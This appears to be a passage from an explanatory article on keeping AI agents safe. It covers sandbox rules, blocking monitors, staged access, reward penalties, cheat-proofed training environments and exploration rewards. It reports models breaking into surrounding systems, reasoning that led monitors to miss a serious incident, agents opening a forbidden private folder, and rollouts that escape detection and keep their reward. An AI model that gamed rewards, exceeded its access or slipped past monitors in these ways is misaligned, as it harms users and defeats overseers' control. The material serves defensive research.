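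Anthropic asks organisations that test its models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards to block internet access by default and check the setup before every test. They should also let the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox first, under close supervision. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the surroundings, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone has left a connection open, the instruction is still a clear rule, but the claim is false and may lead the agent to conclude that whatever it can reach is part of the exercise.

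Anthropic has also added a monitor that blocks suspicious commands before they run, much like the shields researchers use for robots. When Anthropic tested some newer monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, the monitors missed the most serious of the company's four incidents because the reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught such behaviour reliably.

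Developers can also widen an agent's access in stages. The office agent could begin with a mock expense system, then read real records, and later submit claims that a person has to approve. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model built for long tasks, saw failures that its earlier tests had missed, paused access, and used those failures to build new tests. Limiting access kept the number of people and systems at risk small, but the company learned what to test for only after the model had failed in real use.

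Another approach is to make harm expensive during training. OpenAI is extending its use of reward models that detect and discourage unsafe behaviour. Suppose that one of these catches the office agent opening the private folder with probability q and then subtracts a penalty c. If an honest report of failure earns 0, the folder remains profitable on average unless

q · c > 1

The penalty must exceed 1.25 if the chance of detection is 80%, and 5 if it is 20%. Even when the average penalty is sufficient, rollouts that escape detection keep their full reward, so training may favour methods that the detector misses. Anthropic adapted the monitor in its training environments to avoid giving models this incentive. Constrained training could adjust the penalty automatically, but it also depends on detecting the harm.

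Repairing the task removes the incentive to cheat. *Let It Flow* checks that each task is possible by running a known solution, then has a separate model look for ways to pass the tests without achieving the goal. In spring 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards for cheating. It put those back into training only after fixing them. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

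A training task can also reward an honest report that the work is impossible. If the office agent earned a reward of 1 for correctly reporting that the expense system was down, opening the folder would give it no advantage. The grading program would have to check that the system was down, or the agent could learn to give up on tasks that are merely difficult.

These measures may already be having an effect. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the Hugging Face test to see whether models would try to compromise surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, tried to in 56% of the tests. The later Astra model never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several changes, including more careful grading and changes to earlier stages of training, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

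### Rewarding useful exploration

Exploring less does not necessarily make an agent safer or more effective. An agent that ignores its surroundings can repeat the same failed command until it runs out of time. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary training, which rewards only task success, can make agents explore even less. They let agents explore simulated environments freely for up to 100 steps and measured the share of important places, objects and possible actions the agents discovered. For a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this training reduced the share from 28.5% to 18.8%.

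They then added one exploration rollout to training for every five task rollouts. An exploration rollout has no task, and its reward is the share of items on the researchers' list that the agent discovers. The table shows average success on household tasks, science experiments and a crafting game, all in simulation.

| Training | Test procedure | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters |
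|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only | Start the task at once | 68.4% | 73.9% |
| Tasks only | Explore first | 67.4% | 73.5% |
| Tasks and exploration | Start the task at once | 70.9% | 77.2% |
| Tasks and exploration | Explore first | 73.1% | 79.5% |

Exploring before the task helped only the agents that had been trained to explore. The others collected incomplete or misleading notes and did slightly worse than if they had started the task immediately. Exploration training also improved behaviour on failed tasks, where agents repeated actions 24.9% of the time instead of 63.4% and recovered from 20.1% of errors instead of none. Larger models may need this training less, since Claude Opus 4.5 discovered 89.5% of the listed items without it.

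Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a simpler method in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*. Each time the agent receives an observation it has already seen in the same rollout, they subtract one fortieth of the reward for success, so 20 repeated observations remove half of that reward. Unlike an entropy bonus, this penalty does not reward the agent for random wording that leads to the same result.

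With this penalty, a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded on 94.0% of household tasks in ALFWorld and 78.3% of shopping tasks in WebShop. The best earlier methods in the comparison scored 90.6% and 67.1%, though those figures came from other papers. Dupty and colleagues also trained two agents identically except for the penalty. After 100 training steps, the penalised agent repeated observations on 37% of steps, compared with 59% for the other agent, and succeeded considerably more often.

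Less repetition may not explain all of the gains. In ALFWorld, the rate of repeated actions fell from 45% with an earlier method to 12%, but only from 43% to 41% in WebShop, where success rose more. Dupty and colleagues also caution that larger models may repeat themselves less to begin with, and that the method may work differently when there are many more possible actions.

Neither study measured harm, and all the tasks were simulated. With real tools, a penalty for repetition could make the folder problem worse. An agent that keeps trying the broken expense system is penalised each time it sees the same error message, but it isn't penalised for opening the private folder, which shows it something new. Ye and colleagues' reward is less likely to have this effect, because the agent earns it only for discoveries on a list that the designers can restrict to permitted places. It still doesn't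 penalise the agent for looking elsewhere, so both methods would need a separate penalty for crossing a boundary.
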